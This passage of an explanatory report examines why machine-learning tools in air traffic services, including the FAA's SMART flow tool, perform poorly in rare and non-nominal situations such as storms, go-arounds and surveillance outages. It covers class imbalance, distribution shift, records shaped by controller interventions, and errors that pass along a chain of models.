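# Machine Learning in Air Traffic Services: Performance in Rare and Non-Nominal Situations

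## Machine learning in air traffic services, and what counts as a rare or non-nominal situation

Under international rules, air traffic services comprise air traffic control, which keeps aircraft apart; flight information, which gives pilots what they need to know for a safe flight; and alerting, which notifies rescue services when an aircraft is in trouble. Much of the daily work of air traffic control is maintaining a separation minimum, the smallest distance or time the rules permit between two aircraft. For aircraft cruising under radar, this is commonly 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Close to an airport, the horizontal minimum is commonly 3 nautical miles, and it is larger behind a heavy aircraft because of wake turbulence.

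Three groups of controllers handle a flight in turn. Tower controllers are responsible for the runways and the aircraft close to the airport. Approach controllers guide departures as they climb and line up arrivals for the runway as they descend. Area controllers, called en route controllers in the United States, handle aircraft in cruise. Each team is responsible for its own block of airspace, called a sector.

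Traffic managers do flow management, which means matching planned traffic to the capacity of airspace and airports, minutes to hours ahead. They delay departures, change routes or limit the number of flights per hour into a sector. They do not normally talk to pilots. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs 22 en route centres and a national Command Center for flow management in Warrenton, Virginia.

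Nearly all these people work from forecasts. A controller needs to know where two aircraft will be in eight minutes, and a traffic manager needs to know how many flights will be due in the same sector at five o'clock. Older software computes these forecasts from equations of flight and tables of aircraft performance. Machine learning derives them from records of past traffic, and those records are overwhelmingly of ordinary flights on ordinary days.

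### How developers train and test a model

Arrival time at the runway makes a simple example of supervised learning, the most common kind. Developers collect past flights. For each flight i they take an input xᵢ (position, altitude, speed, aircraft type, wind, runway in use) and the known answer yᵢ, the moment at which the aircraft crossed the runway threshold. The model is a function f with adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, of which there may be millions. Training changes θ step by step so as to make the average loss small:

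(1/n) · Σ L( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here n is the number of training flights, and the loss function L assigns a number to each error, such as the square of the difference in seconds.

Developers divide the records into three parts. They fit the parameters on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and keep the test set until the end to estimate the error on flights not used in the fitting. (In aviation, "validation" also means checking that a whole system meets its users' needs.) Developers should divide the records by date, because two flights on the same afternoon share the wind, the runway and often the controller. If one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the estimated error will be too low.

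The model's parameters usually stay fixed while it is in service. It predicts a time for each live flight, but it does not improve until its developers retrain it on newer records.

The usual test result is an average, and an average can conceal a great deal. Suppose that a test set holds 10,000 arrivals, 20 of which broke off their first landing attempt. A model that is wrong by 30 seconds on the ordinary arrivals and by ten minutes on those 20 has a mean error of about 31 seconds. Without the 20 flights the mean would be 30. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

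In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting in a simulator, without recorded answers. At each step it receives the state of the traffic, chooses an action such as a turn or a climb, and receives a reward. The reward might be a small positive number when an aircraft leaves the sector where it should, and a large negative one when two aircraft breach the separation minimum. Training searches for a policy, a rule that assigns actions to states, with the highest expected total reward. Developers usually write that total as Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Unlike with an archive of real flights, developers can stage an engine failure in the simulator as often as they like, but the agent trains only on the kinds of failure that someone thought to program.

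### The main applications in late 2026

Trajectory prediction estimates an aircraft's future positions, and arrival prediction estimates when it will reach the runway or a point before it. Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, has for some years used machine learning to predict the routes flights will actually take, which often differ from their filed plans. It uses these predictions to forecast how busy each sector will be. The tools controllers use to keep aircraft separated still rely mostly on the equations of flight.

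A spacing tool places a marker on the approach controller's radar screen to show how far the next aircraft should be behind the one ahead. To place the marker, the tool has to predict how both aircraft will slow down over the last miles in the current wind. London Heathrow has had a tool of this general kind since 2015. Machine-learned predictions and margins, such as those in EUROCONTROL's COAST method, are a newer addition.

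Speech recognition turns radio calls into text and picks out the callsign and the instruction. Training simulators have used it for years to replace the people who play the pilots. In the control room, it could enter flight data so that controllers don't have to type it, or detect when a readback (the pilot's repetition of an instruction) differs from what the controller said.

Conflict detection finds pairs of aircraft that are going to breach the separation minimum, and conflict resolution proposes a change of heading, level or speed. Controllers have long had detection tools built on geometry and explicit rules. Learned methods are mostly at the research stage, especially for resolution. In Britain's Project Bluebird, for example, the air navigation company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter have worked on AI agents for a simulated copy of real airspace.

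| Application | Status of machine learning in late 2026 | What a wrong output can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory and arrival prediction | In operation for planning; research and trials for separation | A sector fills beyond what its controllers can handle, or arrivals bunch up and have to hold |
| Spacing on approach | Conventional tools in operation; learned parts in early use or on trial | Too small a gap means a wake encounter or a broken-off landing; too large a gap means lost landing slots |
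| Speech recognition | In operation in training simulators; mostly on trial in control rooms | A wrong level or callsign on the screen, or a readback error that nobody catches |
| Conflict detection and resolution | Mostly research | A missed conflict, a proposed turn into a third aircraft, or so many false alerts that controllers stop heeding them |
| Flow advice | In operation in the United States | Overloaded sectors, or delays and detours without need |

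The time left to correct a mistake explains much of the middle column. Two jets flying head-on, each at 480 knots, get 16 nautical miles closer every minute and would cover the 5-mile minimum separation in under 20 seconds. When a poor rerouting proposal is made three hours before departure, several people have time to notice.

### SMART, the FAA's flow tool

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began limited use of a tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) in the airspace around Washington, which includes Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* reported that Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, developed SMART and that airline dispatchers already use its similar product, Flyways AI. The company holds a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek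 GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, the contract also covers Flow Management Data and Services, the replacement for the FAA's ageing flow management system, and SMART runs as an enhancement within that replacement.

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty. It uses them to forecast where traffic will exceed capacity and to recommend routes and departure times. The FAA wants to use it to plan "hours, days and even weeks ahead", according to a press release quoted in FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Before the launch, Flying's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reported that the tool would first cover en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. Davis explained in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*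 that it uses predictive machine learning and no generative AI.

People decide at several points. FAA specialists in Washington check the data and send recommendations to the Command Center. The Command Center passes them to local facilities, whose managers accept or decline them, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026). Controllers remain responsible for separation. Phillip Buckendorf, head of Air Space Intelligence, told KUNR that the tool is for traffic managers and that "the machine never makes a decision".

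Accounts of the tool's purpose differ somewhat. FedScoop wrote that it is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, whereas the airlines' trade association praised its "potential to strengthen safety". An FAA fact sheet that Infobae cited at second hand also mentions help with separation. A flow tool affects safety indirectly in any case, because it influences how many aircraft one controller handles at once.

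The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that it had no part in the design, testing or implementation of SMART and so could not comment on the effect on its members. Dave Riley, a retired controller, told the station that he did not fear the tool, since people still keep the aircraft apart, but doubted that it would do much about the shortage of controllers.

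Members of Congress went further. More than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause the tool in a letter of 9 October, which the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published. They pointed out that 67 people had died in a mid-air collision in the same airspace in January 2025, and that overworked staff tend to rely too much on automated recommendations. Among their questions were these:

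- which models SMART uses, and how the FAA validated their accuracy;
- how the tool performs "under severe weather, degraded data, or system outage conditions";
- whether staff can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and how the FAA documents such overrides;
- what the FAA would measure during a 90-day evaluation, and what result would count as success.

The request about weather, data and outages is central because evidence of good average performance would not answer it. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported that one signatory, Don Beyer of Virginia, had earlier said that a talk with FAA administrator Bryan Bedford eased some of his worries.

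On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of Congress, to examine the FAA's safety risk assessments, performance standards and staff training. One of their fears, quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, was that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". If Davis's description is correct, this worry is somewhat misplaced, because hallucination is a fault of generative models. A predictive model fails by making a confident forecast that turns out wrong.

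The FAA continued the rollout, announcing on 10 November that SMART now covered all 22 en route centres. It reported that the tool had helped to reroute 180 flights since the launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The agency did not explain how it had calculated the savings or against what baseline, and it did not publish how often facilities accepted the recommendations, as Infobae noted. According to Davis, officials said that phased testing, training and assessments had preceded the expansion.

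These figures are thin evidence. The 180 flights over 50 days come to fewer than four a day, at three airports that together handle well over a thousand flights daily. The savings are again averages that do not separate calm days from days with storms or failures. The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any nationwide use, but the 90 days from the launch do not end until 20 December. No independent evaluation appears to have come out by the beginning of that month.

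Three days after the expansion, on 13 November, the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. SMART was immediately suspected as the cause. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reported that Air Space Intelligence denied any connection, and *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the FAA also ruled the tool out the same day. Bedford later testified to Congress that the cause was in the telecommunications network. The ground stop is therefore not evidence for or against SMART's forecasts, and there seems to be no public account of how they performed during it.

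### Rare, non-nominal, or both

Rare and non-nominal situations are different, though people often use "rare" and "abnormal" interchangeably. A situation is rare if it seldom appears in the records, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It is non-nominal if it departs from normal operation as defined by the rules and procedures, as in an emergency, a radio failure, a closure or a loss of surveillance data.

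An Antonov An-124, a very large four-engined freighter, may land at a regional airport once or twice a year. Its flight plan and clearance are normal and the aircraft has no faults, so the flight is rare but nominal. An arrival model trained on that airport's traffic has almost no data on how this type slows down. There is no general official figure for how often such flights occur, because the frequency depends entirely on the airport. The An-124 is common at Leipzig, for example.

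In a go-around, the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away, for example because the runway is still occupied or the approach has become unstable. Go-arounds are non-nominal but familiar, since pilots and controllers train for them and have published procedures. Safety organisations usually quote a rate of one to three per thousand approaches, which is an industry estimate rather than an official count. At an airport with 200,000 landings a year, that is 200 to 600 go-arounds, enough for a model to learn from.

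Loss of surveillance during a storm is both. Surveillance here means radar and the position reports that aircraft transmit. Without it, controllers have to fall back on much larger gaps and on positions that pilots report by voice, just when the storm has closed some of the routes. There is no official rate for the combination, and multiplying two separate rates gives a misleading one. Suppose that a centre loses surveillance in one hour out of 10,000 and has storms in one hour out of 50. If the two were independent, they would coincide in one hour out of 500,000, or about once in 57 years. But lightning and power cuts also damage equipment, so the true figure would be higher. (These rates too are invented.)

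The ground stop of 13 November 2026 is a well-documented case of a rare and non-nominal situation. A technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, was installing a router on a fibre-optic line that had an undetected fault. When the router would not configure properly, he forced the change through. FAA administrator Bedford testified that this set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, which spread through the FAA's network, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports that radar and communications signals became intermittent at 17 of the 22 en route centres, at times on both primary and backup lines. The stop lasted about four hours, and airlines had cancelled 5,000 flights by that evening. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility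 between two types of router. The FAA's own analysis was still preliminary at the time of the hearing, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

News reports give a frequency for nationwide ground stops. WSVN counted three in the past 25 years, and Texas Public Radio counted two since 11 September 2001. These counts agree if WSVN's three include the one on that day. Two in 25 years is a rate of 0.08 a year. If stops occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance that five years of training data contain none is e^(−0.4), or about two in three.

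Even a record that included both events would offer little repetition. In January 2023 the system that distributes notices about hazards failed after contract workers deleted files by mistake. In 2026 the radar and communications signals became unreliable. The airlines received the same order both times, but a model would have received quite different data. The amount of repetition also depends on how broadly the class of situations is defined. FedScoop reported that on the day SMART launched, a construction crew cut a fibre line in New Jersey and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast. Such regional outages are more common than national ones, and it is debatable whether they are examples of the same situation.

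### Out-of-distribution inputs

Engineers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike those on which the model was trained. If p(x) is how densely the training data cover the region around an input x, then x is out of distribution when p(x) falls below some small threshold. In practice, choosing the threshold is difficult, as is estimating p when x has hundreds of components. Unlike "rare" and "non-nominal", the label is always relative to one model and its data. The An-124, for example, is out of distribution for a model trained on data from the regional airport but not for one trained on data from Leipzig.

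A situation can also be rare because it combines common values in an unusual way. Strong easterly winds and landings towards the west may each be common in the records but hardly ever occur together. Checking each value against its own range would not detect this. An input can therefore satisfy every limit in the operational design domain (the stated conditions in which a model is designed to work) and still have almost no similar examples in the training data.

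Distribution shift means that the inputs and outcomes in use differ, as a whole, from those in the training data. A new arrival route can cause it overnight. When it builds up over weeks or months, for example as an airline replaces its fleet, engineers call it drift. In both cases, every individual flight may be nominal.

The opposite case, a non-nominal situation with ordinary input data, is harder to detect. A crew who smell smoke may continue flying as planned for a minute or two before telling anyone. During that time, the model receives an input like thousands of others and predicts a routine arrival, although the aircraft is about to turn back.

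## Why model performance falls in these situations

A model may give a wrong forecast for the flight with smoke on board because nothing in its input has changed yet, and for the An-124 because the records contain too few landings by that type. Collecting more landings would help only in the second case. It is therefore useful to distinguish seven causes of poor performance, although one incident often involves several of them.

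### Training minimises the average error

Because training minimises an average, rare flights have little influence on the result. Suppose that 99.9% of flights are ordinary, and that a model's arrival time is badly wrong for 1% of them. The other 0.1% are unusual, and for those it is badly wrong 40% of the time. The overall error rate is then

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 40% = 1.04%

Eliminating every error on the unusual flights would lower this figure by 0.04 percentage points. A small improvement on the ordinary flights, from 1% to 0.96%, would do the same. If the model isn't flexible enough for both, training will tend to favour the ordinary flights, which supply 999 of every 1,000 terms in the sum. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.)

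The choice of loss function changes how much rare events contribute to the total loss. In the earlier example of 10,000 arrivals, the model was wrong by 30 seconds on ordinary flights and by ten minutes on 20 go-arounds. The go-arounds make up 4% of the total loss under absolute error and 44% under squared error. But training with squared error can improve the go-around predictions only if something in the input distinguishes those flights beforehand. If nothing does, the prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the mean arrival time, so every prediction moves about 1.2 seconds later and the go-arounds remain almost ten minutes out.

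Class imbalance occurs when one category vastly outnumbers another. It is extreme in conflict detection because almost no pairs of aircraft breach the separation minimum, so a detector that never raised an alert would be right nearly all the time.

There are three common remedies in training. Reweighting multiplies each flight's loss by a weight. With a weight of 500 for the unusual flights above and about 0.5 for the ordinary ones, each group carries half the total, and the weighted error rate is 20.5%. Training can now lower that figure a great deal by improving on the unusual flights. Resampling has much the same effect: developers repeat unusual flights in the training set or leave out some of the ordinary ones. Worst-group optimisation replaces the overall average with the highest of the group averages:

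minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ L( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here g is a group of flights (such as go-arounds or a single aircraft type), n_g is the number of flights in it, and the sum runs over those flights.

None of these methods adds information. Unequal weights reduce precision, which statisticians measure with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For 10,000 flights, ten of them unusual, the weights above give an effective sample size of about 40. If a very flexible model reproduces every training example exactly, the training loss is close to zero in every group and the weights hardly matter. Worst-group optimisation requires someone to define the groups in advance, and in a very small group a few mislabelled flights can dominate the result.

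Reweighting also distorts the probabilities a model produces. Suppose a conflict detector trained on equal numbers of conflicts and non-conflicts gives a pair of aircraft a 90% chance of conflict. If only one pair in 1,000 is in conflict in real traffic, the corrected probability is about 0.9%. If alerts were based on the uncorrected figure, more than 99% of those at this level would be false, and controllers would soon ignore them.

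Whatever the training method, developers need to check each group separately. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) requires this for the simulated copy of British en route airspace that Project Bluebird uses. It calls for evidence of accuracy for each manoeuvre and aircraft type, such as descending Boeing 737-800s, as well as for all the traffic together.

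### Few examples leave the fit poorly determined

Suppose the records contain two An-124 landings, and a developer fits a straight line relating approach speed to headwind. A straight line can pass through any two points, so an error of zero is no evidence that the line is right. A neural network has far more adjustable parameters than a line, so many different settings will match a handful of examples equally well but give different predictions for the next landing.

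According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), engineers cannot trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. The report adds that coverage is hard to define, because when an input has thousands of components, as a camera image does, every example is far from every other. Many projects also use data collected for another purpose, with no plan for which conditions to include.

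Even a large archive of flights can lack examples of most combinations of inputs. Project Bluebird has records of over 20 million flights since 2016. European guidance suggests dividing the range of inputs into boxes and checking that the boxes contain examples. With ten input variables in five bands each, there are 5¹⁰ boxes, or nearly 9.8 million. If 20 million flights were spread evenly, each box would hold about two. In reality, most flights fall into a small number of boxes, and the great majority of boxes are empty.

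Developers also remove unusual flights on purpose. Keane and colleagues exclude emergency, military and police aircraft. This is reasonable for a model of normal traffic, but it means that adding more years of records will not add emergencies to the data. They trained their trajectory predictor on flights from July to September 2019, so it had no winter data, and for descents they used only aircraft losing at least 500 feet a minute. Automatic cleaning can remove more. They mention two aircraft recorded by mistake under one callsign. The combined track appears to jump at impossible speed, and a filter might delete it when the two flights should be separated instead. A filter for implausible vertical speeds could also delete a real emergency descent.

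The usual remedy for a small group is to borrow from larger ones. A simple version combines two averages:

estimate = n/(n + k) · (average for this type) + k/(n + k) · (average for similar types)

Here n is the number of flights by the type, and k sets how much weight the estimate gives to the other types. With four An-124 landings and k = 16, the estimate is 20% An-124 and 80% other large freighters. It will vary less than an average of the four landings alone, but it will be consistently too high or too low if the An-124 slows down differently from other freighters. Developers can also train a general model on many airports and then adjust it to one, but this approach has the same weakness.

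Researchers on conflict detection sometimes train a model to find pairs of aircraft that will pass within 10 nautical miles of each other, because pairs that pass within 5 are so scarce. This yields many more examples, but a model may learn little about pairs that will pass at 2 miles from pairs that pass at 9.

### Distribution shift

A model's training data have a joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y, which factors into two parts:

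P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines the main kinds of shift using P(x), which is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | x), which is how the outcome depends on the input. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same, and in concept shift the reverse happens. The paper also defines label shift, in which the frequency of the outcomes, P(y), changes but the inputs that go with each outcome do not.

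An unusually windy winter is an example of covariate shift for an arrival model. Suppose that strong easterly winds blew on 10% of the training days and blow on 40% of the days in use. An aircraft in a given wind still behaves as before, but the model now receives inputs from the thinner part of its data four times as often. Developers can correct for this by weighting each training example by

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x)

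That gives the easterly days a weight of 4 and the rest a weight of about 0.67. With these weights, the average loss on the old data estimates the average loss in use. The method fails where P_train(x) is zero, such as for a wind that never occurred during the training period, because there are no examples to weight.

Storms often produce concept shift. On a clear day, perhaps 95% of arrivals over a certain waypoint continue along the standard route. When a thunderstorm closes that route, controllers reroute nearly all of them. If the model's inputs are position, altitude, speed and flight plan, they may be the same as on the clear day, but the outcome is different. Reweighting the clear-day flights cannot correct this, because they do not show how controllers route traffic during the storm. Developers need outcomes recorded in storms, but each storm is over by the time they have its data,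 and the next one may close a different route.

Whether a storm changes P(x) or P(y | x) depends on which inputs the developers choose. If they include the storm's position and strength, a stormy day becomes an unusual x, and the model can learn from past storms. This is normally an improvement, but these inputs still leave out much of what controllers consider, such as which neighbouring sectors can accept extra traffic.

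The natural remedy for drift is regular retraining on recent data. However, retraining each year on the latest 12 months drops examples of an ice storm three years ago from the training data. Developers can add a permanent set of rare cases to every retraining, but they then have to decide which old cases still represent current procedures.

### Records show traffic after controllers intervened

Controllers act before two aircraft get too close, so the records mostly show what happened after they acted. For any pair of aircraft, let Y(0) be the closest distance without an instruction and Y(1) the closest distance with one. The records contain only one of these distances for each pair, and for aircraft that were on course to collide, it is almost always Y(1).

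A model that predicts the closest distance between aircraft from their positions and headings will learn to associate converging aircraft with safe outcomes, because controllers intervened to keep them apart. Its forecasts are correct for a working control room, where controllers continue to intervene, but using them to decide whether to intervene is dangerous.

ViCBiostat, an Australian biostatistics centre, has described the same mistake in medicine. In historical data, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower death rate than other pneumonia patients because they had received effective treatment in hospital. The output of a model trained on these data suggested that doctors could treat such patients as outpatients.

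Gaume, Olive and colleagues tried to reconstruct the missing outcomes for air traffic in *A Catalogue of Deconfliction Actions Extracted from Historical ADS-B Data*. Among 78,316 flights handled by the Bordeaux control centre in July and August 2022, they found 4,950 cases in which an aircraft above 20,000 feet turned off its planned route. For each case, they calculated where the aircraft would have gone if it had followed its flight plan at the same level and at its average speed over the previous 20 minutes. They then compared its distance from the nearest other aircraft on the path it flew and on the reconstructed path.

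| Closest distance to the other aircraft | Flown path | Reconstructed path |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of cases were below | 7.7 nautical miles | 5.1 nautical miles |
| Half of cases were below | 9.5 nautical miles | 8.0 nautical miles |

Nearly all the flown paths kept the 5-mile minimum, but many of the reconstructed ones did not, so a model trained only on the flown paths would have almost no examples of the event it is meant to predict.

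However, the reconstruction is also a forecast. In one example, the two aircraft would have passed 3.0 nautical miles apart if the deviating one had followed its flight plan, but 5.9 miles apart if it had flown straight ahead. Depending on the assumption, the turn either prevented a breach or was unnecessary. The team assumed the aircraft would have followed its flight plan, although aircraft routinely skip waypoints.

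Renkhoff's *Identifying Potential Conflicts and Corresponding Resolutions in the Upper Airspace* used better data, covering 13 weeks of Swedish traffic and including the controllers' instructions. Matching instructions to manoeuvres gave 877 turns and 12,382 level changes. The reconstructed paths showed a potential conflict for 161 of the turns and 4,803 of the level changes. Renkhoff counted 135 of these turns and 3,720 of these level changes as resolved conflicts because the instruction had increased the distance between the aircraft. To allow for errors in the reconstruction, Renkhoff treated any pair predicted to pass within 10 nautical miles and 1,200 feet as a potential conflict, so some of these pairs would have kept the legal minimum separation without an instruction.

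Another approach is to generate the outcome in a simulator. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, an experimental control agent that repeatedly simulates the plans of all the aircraft in a sector. It also simulates what would happen if radio contact with all of them were lost at that moment, and treats any resulting breach as a conflict to resolve now. This gives an outcome for a situation that hardly ever appears in the records, but that outcome depends on the assumption that every aircraft would continue along its route, offset by its lane.

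Statistical methods for estimating the effect of an action, known as causal inference, need comparable cases with and without the action. Controllers almost always intervene when two aircraft are on a collision course, and an experiment in which they didn't would be too dangerous to allow. Even when controllers left a pair alone, they may have had a reason that is missing from the data, such as a pilot's earlier request to descend.

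Flow management has a similar gap. A model that predicts an airport's capacity needs past capacities to train on, but the records contain only throughput, the number of flights actually handled. On a quiet afternoon throughput is low whatever the capacity. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management*, set out a rule for finding periods in which the two are about equal. A period qualifies if any of three conditions holds:

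- throughput is at or above the airport's 90th percentile;
- throughput is at most 80% of scheduled demand;
- the average delay is at least 15 minutes and at least two flights are late.

They acknowledge that the rule may underestimate capacity during severe weather and other disruptions. During a ground stop elsewhere in the country, for example, few flights arrive, throughput falls far below the schedule, and the rule assigns the airport a low capacity even though its runways are empty.

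### Inputs fail together with the situation

Some events damage the data that a model needs to respond to them. Most airliners calculate their position from satellite signals and broadcast it to the ground through a system called ADS-B. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the position reports stop or become less accurate. Spoofing imitates the signals, and the aircraft may then report a plausible position that is miles from the true one. Either can affect many aircraft in an area at once. A trajectory predictor then starts from false positions just when crews are reporting navigation problems and controllers are busiest. Radar measures position independently, so it can expose the false reports where it is available, but over oceans and remote areas ADS-B may be the only surveillance.

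A radio failure leaves a speech recogniser with no speech to process. A stuck microphone can block a whole frequency, and speech from a pilot wearing an oxygen mask after a loss of cabin pressure sounds quite unlike the calls in the training data.

As with storms and surveillance failures, multiplying the separate rates would badly underestimate how often such combinations occur. Suppose position data and radio are each unavailable in 1% of hours. If these failures were independent, both would occur in 0.01% of hours. But if half the radio failures come from a network fault that also interrupts position data, both occur in at least 0.5% of hours, which is at least 50 times as often. A fault of this kind caused the outage of 13 November 2026, which disrupted both radar and communications.

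In training, developers can hide inputs at random so that the model does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Hiding each input separately will rarely reproduce a real failure, so it is better to remove all the satellite-derived inputs together, or to displace every aircraft in one area by the same few miles. Developers should also mark missing values as missing, because some software fills a gap with the last known value, which looks like a normal input to the model.

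Training on simulated failures prepares a model only for the kinds of failure that were simulated, and it does not restore the lost information. If an aircraft's position is unknown, a well-trained model can at best predict the average outcome for flights that match the remaining inputs, and most of those flights took place on days when everything worked.

### The deciding fact is not among the inputs

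For a given input x, the expected squared error of a model f has two parts:

E[(y − f(x))² | x] = Var(y | x) + (E[y | x] − f(x))²

Better training can reduce the second term, the gap between the model's prediction and the average outcome for a given input, but not Var(y | x), the spread of outcomes among flights with identical inputs.

When a passenger collapses and the captain decides to divert, the surveillance data shows no sign of the decision until the aircraft turns or the crew call. If this happens on one of 1,000 flights with the same position, speed, type and destination, the best possible forecast before then is a 0.1% chance of diversion for each flight.

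Where the alternatives are more evenly balanced, a single forecast can be a path that no flight would take. If half the flights pass north of a storm and half pass south, the average path goes straight through it. A model can avoid this by giving several possible paths with probabilities. Keane and colleagues' predictor generates a set of trajectories to represent the range seen in practice, because controllers usually don't know an aircraft's mass, the crew's response time or their performance settings. A controller can use this range to judge how much room to allow, but not to predict which path a particular aircraft will take.

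Adding the missing fact as an input is the obvious remedy, but it has limits. Crews can set their transponder to 7700 for an emergency or 7600 for a radio failure, and speech recognition could pick up a distress call. However, a crew may be too busy to change the code for some minutes, and 7700 is used for both a heart attack and an engine fire, which can lead to quite different flight paths. The new input is also short of examples, because a model can't learn what usually follows a 7700 code from an archive that excludes emergencies.

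### Errors pass along a chain of models

Air traffic software often connects several models. A speech recogniser transcribes an instruction, another component extracts the cleared level, a trajectory predictor calculates the descent, and a conflict detector compares it with other traffic. If each stage is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 96% of the time. If an unusual situation lowers each stage's accuracy to 90%, the chain's accuracy falls to about 66%.

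A small early error can have a large effect later. Keane and colleagues give the example of a data system that records "descend when ready" as "descend now". The simulated aircraft leaves its level at once, whereas the real one may stay there for several minutes. A conflict detector using the simulated path could miss another aircraft approaching at the old level. The team corrects the label in historical data by using radar to measure how long the pilot waited, but in live operation nobody can measure the delay until it is over.

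To find where an error arises, the project compares the processed data with the real world, the replayed traffic with the processed data, and the predictions with the replay. Developers can also train each later model on the earlier model's actual outputs, errors included, so that its training inputs resemble those it receives in use. But those errors will mostly be ones the earlier model makes in ordinary traffic.

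In flow management, the last stage is often an optimiser that searches for the lowest-cost plan. Suppose a model predicts capacity for 40 arrivals an hour at an airport that can take only 28. If the plan uses all of the predicted capacity, after two hours 24 more aircraft will have set off than the airport can land. Delay in the air typically costs 1.2 to 3 times as much as delay on the ground, according to Wu and colleagues. The optimiser tends to make matters worse because it schedules more flights into periods with high capacity forecasts, which are often the periods when the forecast is too high.

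Wu and colleagues built their optimiser to allow for wrong forecasts. Their model predicts a probability for each possible capacity, P̂. The optimiser then looks for the plan u that is cheapest under the worst distribution Q within a set distance ε of the forecast:

minimise over u: cost(u) + max over Q with d(Q, P̂) ≤ ε of E_Q[ cost of queues ]

The distance d is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. In experiments that shifted the airport capacities away from the forecast, this method cost up to 15.6% less than an optimiser that assumed the forecast was correct.

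That is a best case, and the researchers obtained it by reducing capacities to imitate bad forecasts. Someone also has to choose ε beforehand. If it is too small, the plan gives little protection, and if it is too large, the plan holds flights on the ground unnecessarily on ordinary days. The method also assumes that capacities at different airports are independent, although one line of thunderstorms can reduce several at once.

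### What physics-informed models and synthetic data can add

A physics-informed model combines the equations of flight with corrections learned from data. In the Project Bluebird predictor, the equation for the rate of climb is, leaving out a temperature correction,

dh/dt = (T − D) · V / (m·g) · f(M)

Here h is altitude, T thrust, D drag, V true airspeed, m mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. The last factor, which depends on the Mach number M, sets the share of spare energy that goes into climbing rather than gaining speed. Standard tables give thrust and drag for each aircraft type. The learned part adjusts thrust and airspeed in the climb, and drag and airspeed in the descent, to match recorded flights.

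The equation rules out many impossible trajectories, so the data only have to determine the corrections. This helps most when there are few examples. It can also help under covariate shift, because the laws of motion still hold at altitudes and in winds that are rare in the records. Keane and colleagues claim only that physics can reduce some generalisation errors, which seems right.

An engine failure shows the strength and the limit of the approach. Suppose a twin-engined aircraft is climbing with 100 units of thrust against 60 of drag, leaving 40 to climb with. If one engine fails, thrust falls to 50, which is less than the drag, and the aircraft cannot hold its level at that speed. The equation gives this result without data from any recorded engine failure. A purely statistical model trained only on normal climbs might well predict that the climb would continue. But the equation gives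 the right answer only if someone enters the lower thrust, and the ground system may have no information about the engine. The laws of motion also do not determine which airport the captain will choose or how controllers will reroute traffic around a storm.

Synthetic data are artificial examples that developers add to real training data. Hodge and colleagues describe generative models that produce examples near the edge of the training data, where collecting real ones is expensive or impossible. Project Bluebird uses large language models to generate traffic scenarios. A user specifies the number of aircraft, the routes, the duration and how many pairs should come into conflict, and the model places the aircraft on a simplified grid. With automatic feedback on its mistakes, OpenAI's GPT-5 met every requirement in benchmarks where no aircraft came near each other, including some with 30 aircraft.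 The developers plan to add sudden events such as storms later.

Those benchmarks test whether a scenario matches the request, not whether it resembles real traffic. Keane and colleagues propose to check the resemblance separately, against held-out real data. Real data on emergencies is scarce, however, and their own archive excludes it.

In the notation of the earlier formulas, developers can generate synthetic data for any x they think of, but the outcome y usually has to come from a simulator with rules for how pilots and controllers respond. If the simulated crew always divert to the nearest airport, a model trained on them will predict the nearest airport, however many scenarios the developers generate. Synthetic data are therefore most useful where the response follows from physics or a fixed procedure, and least useful where it depends on judgement under pressure.

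### Which causes more data would cure

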